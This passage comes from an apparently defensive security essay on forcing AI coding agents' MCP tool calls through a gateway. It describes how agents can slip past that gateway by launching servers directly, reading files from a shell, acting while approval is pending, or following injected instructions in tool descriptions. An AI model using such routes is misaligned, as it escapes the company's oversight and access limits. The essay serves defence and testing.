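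Equal counts also don't rule out a leftover entry. If Lee had been on holiday that week, the two totals would have agreed.

A log entry doesn't prove that a control worked. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead while the agent waited for a person to decide. The log could then contain both that action and a later rejection that came too late to prevent it. To test for this, the administrator can send a call that needs approval together with a harmless write to a test project, and check whether the write happens while the call is awaiting approval.

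### Keep the credential at the mediation point

For servers that use a remote account, where the token is stored matters more than whether the program is still on the laptop. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that the systems behind an MCP server authorize requests by the server's identity alone, so the tracker accepts requests from a directly launched server with a valid token just as it does from one behind the gateway.

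If only the gateway has the token, a program launched directly may start and list its tools, but it can't sign in. The assistant needs only a credential for the gateway, and anyone who copies that credential still has to make calls through the gateway.

Deleting the token from the configuration file isn't enough, because such files end up in backups, repositories of personal settings and support bundles, as nate (2026) notes in *Your Team Already Installed Shadow MCP*, a post on Zuplo's blog. The safe order is to give the gateway a new token, switch the clients over, revoke the old token and then run test 3. If the gateway holds a separate grant for each developer, it can cut off one developer without affecting the others.

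Racioppi's design goes a step further by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. A company can do this for HTTP servers it runs itself. A tracker run by another company may accept any valid token, so protecting it depends on keeping tokens off the laptops.

Credential placement has two limits. First, the mediation point must run where the agent can't read its secrets, so a gateway on another machine works but a relay under Dana's account doesn't. Second, Dana may be able to sign in to the tracker's website and create a new token. If the vendor lets administrators disable or approve personal tokens, the company should use that setting. Otherwise, credential placement mainly prevents bypasses that are accidental or made by agents, and does less to stop a determined employee.

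Two further measures can make the route mandatory. Managed client settings can restrict an AI application to the company's approved servers, so it ignores leftover entries. Blocking outgoing traffic except to approved hosts can stop an agent from contacting the tracker directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines such a rule with a gateway for agents that run in containers.

### Tools that act on local files

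A file server usually has no token to remove. When it opens a file, the kernel checks the user account's permissions, and a copy launched directly has the same permissions as one behind a relay. Test 3 will therefore succeed for a file server under Dana's account, wherever the company keeps its other credentials.

If the agent has a shell under the same account, it can read the file with an ordinary command instead of using the server. A rule against `read_file` doesn't affect that command.

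Blocking network traffic doesn't help either. Khan's gate can force an agent's network traffic through a check, but he notes that files, shared memory and other local channels need separate restrictions. His gate's guarantees apply only if every action with an outside effect goes through it.

The agent therefore must not have its own access to the files. The company can run the agent under a separate account or in a container, and give only the mediated server access to the confidential folder. When the agent's account starts its own copy of the server in Test 3, the test should then end with a "permission denied" error. The administrator should also try to open a harmless test file in that folder from the agent's shell.

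This works well for folders the assistant rarely needs, but less well for the project it is editing, because a coding assistant is much less useful if it can't open the source code directly. The company may have to accept direct access to those files and limit what else the assistant can reach.

### A single choke point or several controls

Security writers disagree about how much a company should expect from one gateway. Errico and co-authors recommend using it as the single enforcement point for identity, logging, isolation, data checks and server approval, so that the same policy applies to every agent and server. They acknowledge that a gateway adds delay and complexity and can become a single point of failure, but they publish no measurements of the delay.

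A single gateway is also easier to test. Test 2 requires stopping one service, whereas a company with relays on 40 laptops must check each laptop, because somebody may have removed its relay.

Errico and co-authors claim that users can't bypass the controls of such a gateway. That claim depends on another of their rules, which prohibits local servers on users' machines unless the company has reviewed and approved them. The gateway can't enforce that rule. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement of its own, with "no direct calls and no blind spots", but it covers remote servers.

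The argument for further controls is that a gateway would let some failures through. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* reviews about thirty vulnerabilities from the first sixty days of 2026. In thirteen of them, unvalidated tool arguments reached a shell or code interpreter. A gateway may forward such a call because the user and tool are both permitted. Another six were in inspectors and other supporting tools, which ordinary tool calls don't pass through. The article recommends placing each control at the "earliest trustworthy enforcement point", which for unsafe arguments is the tool's own code.

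It also describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure, its cloud service. An attacker could supply a web address where the server expected the name of a resource, and the server would send its own access token to that address. Checking who called the server wouldn't have prevented this. A limit on outgoing connections could have stopped the token from leaving, and a token with narrower permissions would have reduced the damage.

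Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, reach a similar conclusion from a list of ten MCP risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. They assign five risks mainly to the server's developer and two to the gateway and its surrounding infrastructure. The other three, including malicious instructions in tool descriptions, arise because the model receives data and instructions in the same text, and neither a server nor a gateway can reliably separate them. They tested their scheme on only one server, so the exact division is tentative.

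The paper assigns two risks to the gateway, missing audit records and unapproved servers, both with only medium confidence. For local servers, even medium confidence seems optimistic unless the infrastructure includes an inventory of the laptops.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. InfoQ's article still calls the gateway essential, and Errico and co-authors also want containers and a private registry. A company can also keep its policy in one place and enforce it in several places. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway sends the user, tool and arguments to a separate policy engine, which decides whether to allow the call. A relay on a laptop could query the same engine, so there would be only one version of the rule about `payroll`.

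For the issue tracker, a single gateway that holds the only token works better because it makes most other routes useless. Servers that act on a laptop's files need a relay or container on that laptop, and the company has to include each one in its tests.
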